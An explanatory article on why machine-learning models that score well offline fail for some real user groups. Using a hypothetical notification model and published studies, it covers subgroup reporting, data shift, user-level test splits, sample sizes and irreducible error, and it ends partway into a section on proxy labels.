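# Why machine-learning models that pass offline tests fail with real users, and how to tell before launch

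## What an offline test shows and what it leaves out

A machine-learning model learns a rule from examples and uses it to make predictions, such as whether an email is spam. Before launch, developers usually score the model on stored cases whose right answers they already know. This is called an offline test because no live users take part. Some models do well in these tests but badly once people use them. Sometimes this happens because what the model has to predict follows different rules for different people, or because some kinds of user supplied too few examples to learn from. Both causes are hard to see during development, when the team has only its stored data.

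### A model that sorts notifications

A hypothetical company sells task-tracking software to offices. Its customers complain that they get too many notifications, so a team builds a model to predict which ones matter to each recipient.

Most of the vocabulary such a team uses appears in the glossary of Zinkevich's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to Google's engineering practice. Each notification is an instance, which is something the team wants a prediction about. Its features, or inputs, are its recorded properties, such as the sender, the wording and the hour. Its label is the right answer, here "matters" or "does not matter", and an instance together with its label is an example. The target concept is the rule that actually links inputs to right answers, and the model is an attempt to learn that rule from a limited number of examples.

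In a pilot, recipients label 1,000 notifications, of which 900 went to people in software teams and 100 to people in customer-support teams. These are two user groups, meaning sets of people who share a trait or a way of using the product that may affect how well the model works for them. The team splits its examples into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, on which the team scores it. The two sets must not overlap, because a model could get a perfect score on its training examples by memorising them. With only 1,000 examples, the team holds back a tenth, trains the model on the rest and scores it on the held-back tenth, then repeats this with a different tenth until every notification has been a test case once. The team decided in advance to require 85% accuracy overall and 80% in each group.

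| User group | Notifications | Correct predictions | Accuracy | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software teams | 900 | 828 | 92% | 80% |
| Support teams | 100 | 70 | 70% | 80% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 898 | 89.8% | 85% |

The overall figure in the bottom row is a weighted average, 0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 70 = 89.8, with nine tenths of the weight on the group that does well. Someone who looked only at that row would launch. For this reason, *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends that researchers report the worst group's score next to the average.

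Gaps of this size occur in real systems. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) compares programs that detect fake news. One of them, MMDFND, averaged 88.65% on a collection of Chinese social-media posts, but it scored 97.37% on posts about the military and 75.00% on posts about science. Two other detectors had nearly equal averages, 91.58% and 91.63%, but scored 86.96% and 89.66% in their weakest subjects. A team comparing only the averages would have missed this difference, which users interested in those subjects would notice.

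### When a test score carries over to new cases

The notification model made 102 mistakes in 1,000, an error of 10.2%. That number describes the pilot. What the team wants to know is the error on notifications nobody has seen yet, and the step from one to the other needs assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set them out. They call the average error on the test data the empirical error, and the average error over endless new cases from the same source the expected error. The empirical error is a sound estimate of the expected error under three conditions:

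- The test data are independent of the model, so that, for example, no test case was also a training case.
- The test cases are independent draws from one and the same distribution, that is, from one source in which each kind of case turns up with a fixed frequency.
- There are enough test cases. The 100 support notifications pin down the 70% much more loosely than the 900 software notifications pin down the 92%.

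Even when all of this holds, the estimate applies only to new cases from the population that supplied the test set. Careful scoring cannot show whether the people who use the product after launch belong to that population.

Suppose the mix of users changes after launch. The software teams in the pilot were early enthusiasts, and support departments now sign up in large numbers, until 60% of notifications go to software teams and 40% to support teams. The model is still right 92% of the time for software teams and 70% for support teams, but its overall accuracy is now 0.6 × 92 + 0.4 × 70 = 83.2%, below the 85% that the team requires. The technical literature calls this covariate shift, which means that the proportions of different inputs change while the right answer for each input stays the same.

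The team could have done this calculation before launch. If *s* is the share of notifications that go to software teams, overall accuracy is 70 + 22*s* per cent, which drops below 85% once *s* is under about 68%. The team therefore only needed to ask whether support might ever receive more than about a third of the notifications, not forecast the exact share. The calculation assumes that support teams who join later resemble those in the pilot, and 100 notifications are weak evidence of that.

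Medicine has the best-documented cases, because doctors often use a prediction model from one hospital at another. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* explains that performance can vary with case mix, the make-up of the patient population, even where each predictor has the same effect on risk everywhere. For example, researchers developed the Wells score, a checklist for deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot, usually in the leg), on hospital outpatients, and it does not rule the condition out reliably enough among patients in general practice. Models for diagnosing appendicitis in children also did worse at a second hospital, and *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity* attributes part of the drop to a difference in the share of children who had appendicitis. The rest may have come from differences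 in referral habits, record-keeping and the patients themselves.

The drop is not always large. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, a systematic review, found that models for intensive care tended to do worse on outside data, but by less than expected from earlier studies. The review suggests that this may be partly because it measured performance with the AUROC, which may react weakly to changes in the data. The AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it. In a 2019 contest to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the AUROC fell only mildly at a new hospital. But on a second measure, which gave credit for warnings that came in time to be useful, the models scored worse than if they had made no predictions.

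### When the right answer itself changes

In concept shift, the relationship between input and answer changes, so the same input now calls for a different answer. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) uses hospital examples to contrast this with a change in the mix of inputs. The mix changes if a model trained on younger patients is used on older ones. The relationship changes if the hospital revises its treatment protocol, because the same patient with the same readings may then have a different outcome. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives an example that doesn't involve time. Whether a news article counts as local or world news depends on where the newspaper is, so two editors can correctly give the same article different labels.

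The urgency of a notification can also depend on who receives it. "A customer has replied to ticket 4471" may be the most urgent message of the day for the support agent who owns the ticket, and clutter for an engineer copied in last month. If the model's inputs do not include the recipient's role, it receives the same input in both cases, even though the right answers differ.

If only the mix of groups changes, the old test scores for each group remain valid and the team just needs to reweight them. But if the relationship between inputs and labels changes, the stored labels are wrong for the new setting and the team needs new ones. Both changes can happen at once, and *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* warns that a method designed for only one of them will not handle the combination.

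### What one software company learned

*Beyond the technical challenges for deploying Machine Learning solutions* (Flaounas, 2017) describes the workplace-software company Atlassian's early experience of building machine learning into its products. It names three problems that may appear only when a prototype reaches real users: the system may fall short of the minimum performance the product requires, the target concept may not be learnable "for all users and all the different ways they use the product", or the team may need more data.

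Missing the minimum is a symptom, and the other two faults are possible reasons for it. In the notification example, the model scored 83.2% where the team needed 85%, because it scored only 70% in support. That 70% could mean that 100 examples were too few for the model to learn what matters to support staff. It could equally mean that a rule that fits software teams does not fit support staff, or that the inputs leave out something the answer depends on. Each cause calls for a different response, but the offline score is the same in every case. The problem also extends to different ways of using the product, since the same agent may want different notifications on a night shift and on an ordinary afternoon.

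The paper is modest evidence because it describes one company's experience in a few pages and doesn't count how often each problem occurred. Other reports support its findings. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022) reviews published accounts from many industries and notes that a validation set which developers split off from their training data may not be sufficient for a live product. That survey gives no failure rate either, so there is much better evidence for how these failures happen than for how often they do.

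Many failures after launch have nothing to do with any of this. Yan (2020), in *6 Little-Known Challenges After Deploying Machine Learning*, gives the example of somebody changing the values in a database column from "male" to "Male". The model's software no longer recognises the entries and treats them as blank, so predictions get worse without any error appearing. Zinkevich reports that a data table at Google's app store went six months without an update, and that refreshing it raised the install rate by 2%. Conditions also change, so a model that was right in spring may be out of date by autumn. Engineers deal with such faults by monitoring the running system. The trouble with the support teams would remain even if these faults were fixed, because it comes from the users and the data they supplied.

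### How good any model could be

Atlassian's product managers had to decide early whether to fund an idea, so they wanted to know how confident the specialists were of reaching some minimum performance. Flaounas observed that little research existed to help with that estimate. Practitioners relied instead on rules of thumb and their memory of similar systems.

Some errors are unavoidable for any model. Suppose that, among notifications with identical inputs, seven in ten matter to the recipient and three do not. The best possible policy is to predict "matters" every time, which will be wrong for 30% of them. The unavoidable error, averaged over all inputs, is called the noise floor, or Bayes error. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) explains that the floor separates the shortcomings of a model from the difficulty of the task, and that when a model is already close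 to the floor, more training or a larger model is unlikely to help. The floor depends on the inputs. If the team also recorded whether the recipient was on duty, it might become possible to distinguish some of the notifications that matter from those that don't, and the floor would drop.

Researchers have since built tools for estimating the noise floor. *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) describes Snoopy, a system that takes a dataset and a target accuracy and reports whether the target is realistic. It is a response to "unrealistic expectations", the paper's term for projects that could never have reached their target with the data they had. Snoopy gives each case the label of the most similar other case and counts how often that label is wrong. An old theorem converts this error rate, *R*, into a lower limit for the noise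 floor, which for two possible answers is *R* / (1 + √(1 − 2*R*)). If the borrowed label is wrong 32% of the time, the floor is at least 0.32 / 1.6 = 20%, so no model can exceed 80% accuracy.

However, the theorem assumes unlimited data. Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025), in *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, tested several estimators on simulated data with a known lowest achievable error rate. To get a 95% confidence range narrower than five percentage points, they needed at least 1,000 samples of each class, and 2,500 with as few as four features. The support teams supplied 100 notifications in all. Ushio and colleagues use soft labels, which give the probability of each answer instead of a plain yes or no. One way to get them is to average many people's judgements of the same case, but only the recipient can judge whether a notification matters to them. So Flaounas's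 complaint still largely holds for a small group of users.

Comparing the model with a simple heuristic, a rule that a person can write down, takes less work and is possible from the start. Flaounas advises teams to consider heuristics first and turn to machine learning when they are too inaccurate or have grown too complicated. Zinkevich's rule of thumb is that if machine learning would bring a 100% improvement, a heuristic will get a team halfway there. The notification team could flag every message that mentions the recipient by name and score that rule on the same 1,000 examples, one group at a time. If the rule gets more than 70% right for support, the team doesn't yet have a good reason to use the model for that group.

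The comparison also guards against misleadingly high overall accuracy. If only one notification in ten mattered, a program that marked them all unimportant would be 90% accurate, slightly better than the model's 89.8%. But the program's balanced error rate, the average of its error rates on notifications that matter (100%) and those that don't (0%), would be 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

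## Building a test set that stands for future users

Because an offline score holds only for the population that supplied the test cases, a team has to decide who its future users are before it collects labels, and build the test set around them. The procedure is short:

1. List the people who will use the product and the different ways in which they will use it.
2. Count the test cases in each of those groups, and count the people who supplied them.
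3. Split by user, so that no person's data appear in both the training set and the test set. If the product will go to new sites, hold out whole sites. If conditions change over time, train on earlier data and test on later data.
4. Report the score of every group separately, with its margin of error.

The list of expected users should come from the sales plan and the customers, because the pilot data contain only the people who took part. For the notification team, it would include software and support staff, managers, night-shift agents, and engineers copied in on other people's tickets. If each recipient in the pilot labelled ten notifications, the 900 software notifications came from 90 people and the 100 support notifications from ten. If only one of those ten works nights, all the team's data on night-shift support come from that person. If no manager took part, the team has no score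 for managers, and its report should show a blank there instead of the overall 89.8%.

The choice of groups affects which problems the test can reveal. If the only groups are "software" and "support", the test cannot reveal a problem with night shifts. With fifty groups, most will have too few cases to score. Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021) point out in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* that reporting performance separately for different groups involves many design choices, some of which change the results and therefore the conclusions. They ask teams to document those choices.

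Separate scores can also mislead if the people tested aren't typical of their group. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) warns that such scores may be invalid when selection bias has made the data unrepresentative, unless the team states its assumptions about how the bias arose. If the ten support agents volunteered because they were fed up with their notifications, their 70% may not apply to their colleagues.

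### How a random split lets a model recognise people

The notification team tested on randomly chosen tenths of its data, holding each one back from training, so a typical recipient with ten notifications had about nine in the training set when the tenth was tested. The model could learn that whoever receives messages about a particular project marks nearly all of them as important. That would help it predict the held-back notification but would be useless for a new customer.

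In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) show how a random split can inflate a test score, using four imaginary people and a program that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor guide to illness here, and the program is correct about half the time when it classifies somebody new. But if each person is recorded ten times and the recordings are split at random into training and test sets, the program can match a test recording at 0.4 metres per second to training recordings at exactly that speed, all from the same healthy person. It scores 100% by identifying the person and copying the diagnosis.

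The same thing happened with real data. Saeb and colleagues took 10,299 short smartphone recordings of 30 people who were sitting, standing, lying down, walking, or going up or down stairs, and trained a model to identify the activity. When they split the recordings at random, the error was about 2%, whether they used two people or all 30. When they split by user, the error was 27% with two people and 9% with 30, and it levelled off at about 7% when the model trained on all but one of the 30. The random-split error is suspicious because it stayed at about 2%, while a model that was learning how people move should improve as it trains on more of them.

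With real data nobody knows the true error on all future users, so Saeb and colleagues also ran a simulation. They built each simulated reading from four parts:

reading = *aβ* + *bu* + *cv* + *dε*

Here *β* is +1 for a patient and −1 for a healthy person, *u* is a quirk that stays the same in all of one person's records, *v* varies from record to record, and *ε* is a little extra noise. The constants *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* set the strength of each part. The researchers simulated between 4 and 32 people with 100 records each, trained a model to tell patients from healthy people, and found its true error by testing it on ten freshly simulated people. Splitting by user gave an error close to the true one. Splitting by record gave an error that was far too low, especially with few people, and still too low with 32.

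A review of 62 studies that used phones or wearable sensors to predict medical outcomes found that 28 had mistakenly split their data by record instead of by user. Among the 47 studies that reported a usable error figure, the median error was 5.6% for those that split by record and 13.0% for those that split by user. The studies tackled different problems, so the split may not account for the whole gap. The two kinds of study were cited about equally often, so readers do not seem to have noticed the mistake.

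### The objection that splitting by user can mislead too

Max Little, who reviewed the paper before publication, disagreed with its advice. The journal published the dispute as Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, which contains sections by Little and a second reviewer, Gaël Varoquaux, and a reply from Saeb's team.

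Little starts from the theory of cross-validation, which requires training and test cases to be independent and to come from the same distribution. Suppose each person's readings cluster around their own typical value but are otherwise independent. A random split then meets both requirements, because everybody's cluster appears on both sides. A split by user breaks the second requirement, because the test people's clusters are missing from the training set. The model is trained without part of the pattern it needs, so the measured error comes out too high. On this view, the 7% error in the activity data might be too high, and not only the 2% too low. Little supported the argument with voice recordings from Parkinson's patients, in which each person's readings had a different distribution, while successive readings from one person were almost uncorrelated.

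Little's second objection does not depend on the theory. If all the healthy people in a dataset happen to be younger than the patients, a model can diagnose by age. Splitting by user doesn't prevent this, and people may trust the result more because the team used the approved method. Little advised running both kinds of split and, if the results differ, finding out what the model is using to make its predictions.

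Saeb's team replied that the right split depends on the purpose of the test. If a product will diagnose new patients, its training data won't include their records, so the test should also use patients the model wasn't trained on. They wrote that with a small dataset split by record, one could appear to diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses. Their argument assumes that the people in the study are a random sample of the people the product will serve. They also conceded that developers who repeatedly look at test results end up tuning the model to the test set, so even a split by user can overstate how well the model performs.

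Varoquaux agreed that a model's intended use should determine how it is tested. A model for new patients needs a test on new patients, one for other hospitals needs a test on other hospitals, and one that forecasts a patient's progress from their own past needs a test on their later measurements. A team building a blood-pressure ring makes a similar point in *A wearable electrical hemodynamic imaging ring* (2026). The team defends having the same people in the training and test sets when the aim is to compare models within one defined population, and ran separate analyses to see how well the results generalise.

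For a product that will serve people who aren't in its training data, Saeb's team makes the stronger case, and later evidence supports it. In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) devised a direct test for whether a model is recognising people. They shuffled the diagnoses between people, giving all of one person's records the same new label, and then split by record as before. The shuffled labels carry no information about disease, so a model can beat chance only by recognising individuals. On voice recordings from 22 people, the AUROC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) averaged about 0.95 with shuffled labels. The score with the true labels was no better, so the model had learned little except who was speaking. The effect weakened as the number of people grew. Chaibub Neto and colleagues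 also found some of the underfitting that Little predicted, but concluded that it could not explain the gap on its own and would shrink if more people were recruited.

Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, used the telemonitoring dataset behind Little's own illustration, which has 5,875 voice recordings from 42 patients, to predict how severe each patient's symptoms were. The model's R², the share of the variation in severity that it accounts for, was 0.105 with a split by record and −0.037 with a split by user, which is slightly worse than giving every patient the average score. Little could still reply that 42 people are too few to learn from, but the model would not work for a new patient.

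The notification team sells to people who were not in the pilot, so it has to score its model again with the data split by user. The figures could plausibly stay at 92% and 70%, because ten notifications give a model little to recognise a person by. If they do, the team can rule out that the model gets its numbers by recognising individual users. Little's second objection still applies, because the new split doesn't remove the effect of anything that distinguishes the pilot's software teams from other software teams, such as their enthusiasm.

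### Ways to spoil a split by user

The identifiers used to keep people separate may be wrong. *IMU-Bench* (2026), a collection of tests for wrist sensors, describes a public dataset in which test participant 48 was an exact copy of training participant 46. In an office, one person may have two accounts, or a whole support desk may share a mailbox. Two colleagues may also receive the same message about the same ticket, which puts near-identical cases in both the training and test sets even if no person appears in both. Holding out whole companies avoids that and is closer to what happens when the product goes to a new customer.

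Many teams repeat a split several times and average the results, to see how much the score depends on who is in the test set. Datta and Miranda Soberanis found that this does not work if a team only shuffles the rows before using GroupKFold, a standard tool for splitting by group in the scikit-learn library. Ten shuffles divided people the same way every time. A team that did not know this would think it had ten separate results that agreed, when it had repeated the same split.

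Test labels can leak into training before the data is split. Datta and Miranda Soberanis had another dataset with one blood sample from each of 59 people, so nobody could be in both the training and test sets. Each sample had 22,277 measurements. Before splitting the data, they used everyone's diagnosis to pick the 50 measurements most strongly related to Parkinson's disease. The AUROC was 0.998, compared with 0.711 when they picked the measurements using only the people in the training set.

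Trying many versions of a model has a similar effect. Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, simulated studies in which there was nothing to find, picked the best of eight models in each, and tested whether it beat chance. The test was meant to give false alarms in 5% of studies. It gave them in 24% when it ignored how the model had been picked, and in 4% when it repeated the selection as part of the test. These rates are approximate because each setting had only 25 to 30 simulated studies. The usual protection is a final test set that nobody looks at until the team has chosen its model.

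Even a clean split by user gives unreliable results when there are few users. Alve also tried to detect depression from the phone data of 38 students, seven of whom were depressed. Six random splits of the students gave AUROCs from about 0.62 to 0.82, so reporting only one split could have made the method look weak or promising.

### What an average can hide

Teams usually launch whichever of their candidate models scores best. That makes sense if the models rank in the same order on new data, as they do on many benchmarks. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line" because plotting each model's accuracy on the old data against its accuracy on the new data gives a roughly straight, rising line. Many took it as evidence that models seldom rely on shortcuts, which are features that go with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere.

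Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the rising line can come from averaging over very different cases. Their method, OODSelect, works as follows:

1. Train a large number of varied models on data from the first setting. They trained 1,800 for chest X-rays and up to 4,200 for other tasks.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out data from the first setting.
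3. Run every model on every case from the new setting, and record whether it was right.
4. Choose how many of the new cases to select, and search for the selection of that size on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with accuracy in the first setting. The search gives every case a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights in small steps.
5. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the search.

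The X-ray models were trained on four collections of images to decide whether an image showed any abnormality, then tested on a fifth collection of 71,433 images. Across the whole fifth collection, the correlation between models' accuracy on the original collections and on the new one was 0.86. On a selected subset of 55,000 images, about three quarters of the total, it was −0.60, so models that did better on the original collections tended to do worse on the subset. A more detailed listing in the same paper gives −0.46 for a subset of that size, so the exact figure is uncertain, but both are clearly negative. Other benchmarks had much smaller subsets of this kind. In one that asks models to recognise objects in sketches, the largest was 6% of the images.

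A search can find a bad subset in almost any data. For example, anyone could combine the notification model's 102 mistakes with 102 of its correct predictions to get a set on which it is only 50% accurate, but that would reveal nothing about future users. Salaudeen and colleagues have better evidence. The negative correlation also appeared, though more weakly, in models that the search had not used, including models of a different design. Random subsets of the same size kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets made up of the images that most models got wrong rarely reversed it, so the difficulty of the images alone does not explain the result.

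However, the check used new models on the same images. It gives good reason to think that something in those 55,000 images misleads models trained on the other four collections. It doesn't show that three quarters of the next hospital's patients would be affected, and the subset isn't defined in a way that would let a hospital tell whether a new patient belongs to it. A correlation across models is also weak evidence about any particular model. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes one of the researchers saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". Those percentages match the sizes of the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. At −0.3 the ranking is only loosely reversed, so the best average model may still do well on the subset.

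A subset found by a search is best treated as a lead to check on new data. Salaudeen and colleagues found that X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest or with conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs. A hospital can define these groups in advance, so it can collect new X-rays from such patients and score the models on them.

A team doesn't need to search for groups it already knows about. Suppose the notification team had a second candidate that was right 90% of the time for software teams and 80% for support teams. In the pilot it would score 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 80 = 89.0%, slightly below the first model's 89.8%, and the team would discard it. If support teams later received 40% of the notifications, the second model would score 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 80 = 86%, against 83.2% for the first. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue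 more generally, in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, that a test on new data reveals a model's reliance on shortcuts only if the new data include a change that makes those shortcuts fail. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited seem to lack such a change. The notification team would therefore need to test on companies that differ from the ones in the pilot.

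### How many test cases each group needs

Suppose the team wants to measure an accuracy of about 80% to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If the test cases are independent, the number it needs is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the expected accuracy and *d* is the margin. With *p* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.03 this gives 683 cases. It applies to each group separately, because software notifications do nothing to narrow the margin for support.

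Notifications from the same user are often correlated, though. If the model misjudges what a user cares about, it will probably get several of that user's notifications wrong. The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures this. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) defines it for its own repeated tests as the share of the variance that lies between tasks rather than between repeats of one task. Here, users take the place of tasks, and their notifications take the place of repeats. At *ρ* = 0, the model's results on one user's notifications are no more alike than its results on different users' notifications. At *ρ* = 1, the model gets either all of a user's notifications right or all of them wrong. If each user supplies *m* cases, the team has to multiply the number of cases it would need if they were independent by the design effect, 1 + (*m*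 − 1)*ρ*.

With ten cases per user and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the team needs 1,913 cases from 192 users. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of cases per user.

| Cases per user | Cases needed | Users needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 683 | 683 |
| 5 | 1,230 | 246 |
| 10 | 1,913 | 192 |
| 50 | 7,376 | 148 |
| 100 | 14,206 | 143 |

Going from 10 to 100 cases per user takes more than seven times as much labelling and reduces the number of users needed by only 49. With fewer than 137 users (683 × 0.2), no amount of labelling will reach the 3-point margin. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the same kind of limit for people's ratings of AI answers, where further judgements from one cluster eventually add almost nothing.

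The 0.2 is an assumption, and the team should replace it with an estimate from its own pilot, because published values vary. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.077 in an experiment with ten runs on each of 36 facts. That still gave a design effect of 1.69 and raised the number of runs needed per group from 97 to 164. The effect can be much larger. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, cites work in which the margin of error more than tripled once the analysis allowed for repeated sampling of the same item. Because the number of cases needed grows with the square of the margin, bringing a tripled margin back down takes nine times as many cases. Instead of using the formula, the team can use the bootstrap, which means repeatedly drawing whole users at random from the test set, recalculating the accuracy each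 time, and seeing how much it varies.

The pilot had ten support users with ten notifications each. At a correlation of 0.2, their 100 notifications carry as much information as about 36 independent ones, so the margin around the 70% is about 15 points either way. If the team had treated all 100 as independent, it would have calculated a margin of 9 points, or 61% to 79%, and concluded that support falls short of the required 80%. The more realistic range is about 55% to 85%, which includes 80%. Even that is a little too narrow, because the formula is unreliable with only ten people. If the same ten users labelled 100 notifications each, the margin would shrink only to about 13 points. For software teams, with 90 people, it is already about 3 points.

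If the measured accuracy for support agents stays near 70%, a margin of 8 points is enough to tell whether their true accuracy is below 80%. That margin takes 353 notifications from 36 people, so the team would need to recruit 26 more support agents. This is a much smaller job than finding the 192 needed for a 3-point margin.

For 20 groups at the 3-point margin, the team would need 13,660 independent cases, or 38,260 cases from 3,840 users at about ten cases each. Overlapping groups reduce the total, since a night-shift support agent counts towards both "support" and "night shift". With 20 groups, the team should also expect about one of its 95% ranges to miss the true value by chance, so if a single group scores poorly, the team should collect more data from that group before changing the model.

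Small groups will need a larger share of the test set than they have among users. If the team recruits as many support agents as engineers, the plain average over all test cases no longer reflects how the model would perform in a real office, so the team has to weight each group's score by its expected share of users.

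## When one model cannot be right for every group of users

Suppose the notification team recruits the extra support agents, and the model still gets only about 70% of support's notifications right. The weak score is then probably real, and the team's first thought may be to collect more training examples. More examples of the same kind will not help much, however, if one of the following is true:

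- The same notification calls for different answers in different groups, and the model's inputs do not include the group.
- The inputs carry too little information about what one group needs.
- The team trains on a proxy label, a recorded signal such as a click that stands in for what it wants to predict, and the signal means different things in different groups.

### The lowest error without knowing the group

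A build alert goes out when the latest version of a program fails its automatic checks. Suppose that an alert matters if its recipient acts on it, and that software teams act on 90% of build alerts and support teams on 20%. The alerts look the same whoever receives them, and the model's inputs don't include the recipient's team.

Let *p* be the chance that a notification with a given input matters. A model that predicts "matters" is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and a model that predicts "does not matter" is wrong with probability *p*. The best possible model makes whichever prediction is wrong less often, so its error on that input is the smaller of the two numbers, written min(*p*, 1 − *p*). Averaging over all inputs gives the noise floor, which is the part of a model's error that remains when its other two parts, bias and variance, are zero:

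noise floor = average over all inputs of min(*p*, 1 − *p*)

In the pilot, 90% of notifications went to software teams. If build alerts split the same way, the chance that one matters is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 83%. The best group-blind model therefore predicts "matters" every time and is wrong for 17% of build alerts.

A group-aware model takes the recipient's team as one of its inputs, so it can predict "matters" for software teams and "does not matter" for support teams. It is wrong 10% of the time for software teams and 20% of the time for support teams, so its overall error is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20% = 11%.

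| Software / support mix | Build alerts that matter | Lowest error, group-blind | Lowest error, group-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | 83% | 17% | 11% |
| 60 / 40 | 62% | 38% | 14% |

The 6-point gap between the two models in the pilot looks small only because few of the alerts go to support teams. For those teams, the group-blind model is wrong 80% of the time and the group-aware model 20%. When support's share of alerts rises to 40%, the gap grows to 24 points. If software teams received fewer than about 43% of the alerts, the best group-blind prediction would switch to "does not matter", and the model would be wrong for software teams 90% of the time. Collecting a million more alerts would not reduce these errors. It would only allow a more precise estimate of the group-blind model's accuracy, which is 83% in the pilot and 62% when support's share is 40%.

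Build alerts could account for the support teams' whole shortfall. If a fifth of what those teams receive were build alerts, knowing the team would raise their best possible accuracy by 0.2 × (80 − 20) = 12 points, the difference between 70% and 82%.

The calculation assumes that no other input reveals the team. If support teams get most of their alerts at night, for example, the hour partly reveals the team, and the lowest possible error falls somewhere between the two figures. Two groups need different predictions only when their values of *p* lie on opposite sides of 50%. If support teams acted on 60% of build alerts instead of 20%, "matters" would be the best prediction for both groups, and at a 60/40 mix the lowest possible error would be 22% with or without the team as an input.

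That dividing line moves if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If hiding an alert that matters does five times as much harm as showing one that doesn't, the model should show every alert with more than a one-in-six chance of mattering. Support's 20% is above that threshold, so the two groups no longer need different treatment, even though they still differ.

### A general limit on serving two groups with one rule

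Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit that covers any two groups. They consider a rule that a model learned from one group, the source, and ask how badly it can do on another, the target. Out of all the rules that this kind of model could learn, they pick the one with the smallest combined error on the two groups. They call that combined error λ (lambda):

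λ = source error of the best joint rule + target error of the best joint rule

Their theorem, leaving out a term that shrinks as the samples grow, is:

target error ≤ source error + *D* + λ

Here *D* measures how different the two groups' inputs are. For any two candidate rules, compare how often they disagree on one group's inputs with how often they disagree on the other's; *D* is the largest such difference over all pairs of rules. A team can estimate *D* from unlabeled inputs, but it needs labels from both groups to find λ.

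For build alerts, the rule "always matters" has an error of 10% on software teams and 80% on support teams, which add up to 90%. The rule "never matters" has errors of 90% and 20%, which add up to 110%. The first is therefore the best joint rule, and λ is 90%. If the inputs include the team, the model can use the first rule for software teams and the second for support teams, which lowers λ to 10 + 20 = 30%.

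The theorem only gives a ceiling on the error. In the group-blind case, the inputs are identical, so *D* is zero and the ceiling is 10 + 0 + 90 = 100%, while the real error for support teams is 80%. More usefully, Ben-David and colleagues conclude that when λ is large, no single rule does well on both groups, so training on the source alone cannot produce a good rule for the target. Their theory is mostly of use when λ is small. Their example is a spam filter, which a developer can adapt to a new user because people generally agree on what counts as spam. Office workers agree less about which notifications matter.

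### When the inputs are less informative for one group

Even the group-aware model is wrong about 20% of support's build alerts, compared with 10% of the software teams'. Knowing the team does not close that gap, because something else determines which alerts matter to a support agent. The gap can be much wider. Suppose support agents are notified when a customer replies to a ticket, but the notification matters only to the agent who owns the ticket, and half the agents who receive it are owners. If the inputs don't record ownership, every model will be wrong about half of these notifications, even if it knows that the recipient works in support.

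Here one group's inputs are worse. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, showed that errors can be unequal even when everyone's inputs are equally good and the data are unlimited. In their example, a model must estimate students' knowledge from an exam score. There are two groups of students, one twice as large as the other. In arbitrary units, the larger group's knowledge averages 1 and the smaller group's averages 4. Each exam score is the student's true knowledge plus a random error, which is typically the same size for everyone.

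Because the scores are noisy, the best straight-line prediction only partly trusts them:

predicted knowledge = 6/11 + 8/11 × exam score

This pulls each student's estimate towards the overall average of 2. An average student in the larger group gets an estimate of 1.27 instead of 1, and one in the smaller group gets 3.45 instead of 4. The mean squared error is 0.64 in the larger group and 0.90 in the smaller one.

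If the model is also given each student's group, its estimates are right on average in both groups. However, two students with the same knowledge now get different estimates, and in this example the one from the smaller group gets an estimate 1.8 units higher. Khani and Liang found the same pattern in real data. Adding noise widened the gap between groups in records of school grades and of crime rates in US communities, where the groups had different averages and spreads, but it made no difference in data on law students, where the groups were alike.

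### When the recorded label means different things

Hospitals and insurers in the United States use commercial programs to pick out patients who need extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one such program at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The program is meant to find people with complex health needs, but its label is the cost of each patient's care in the following year.

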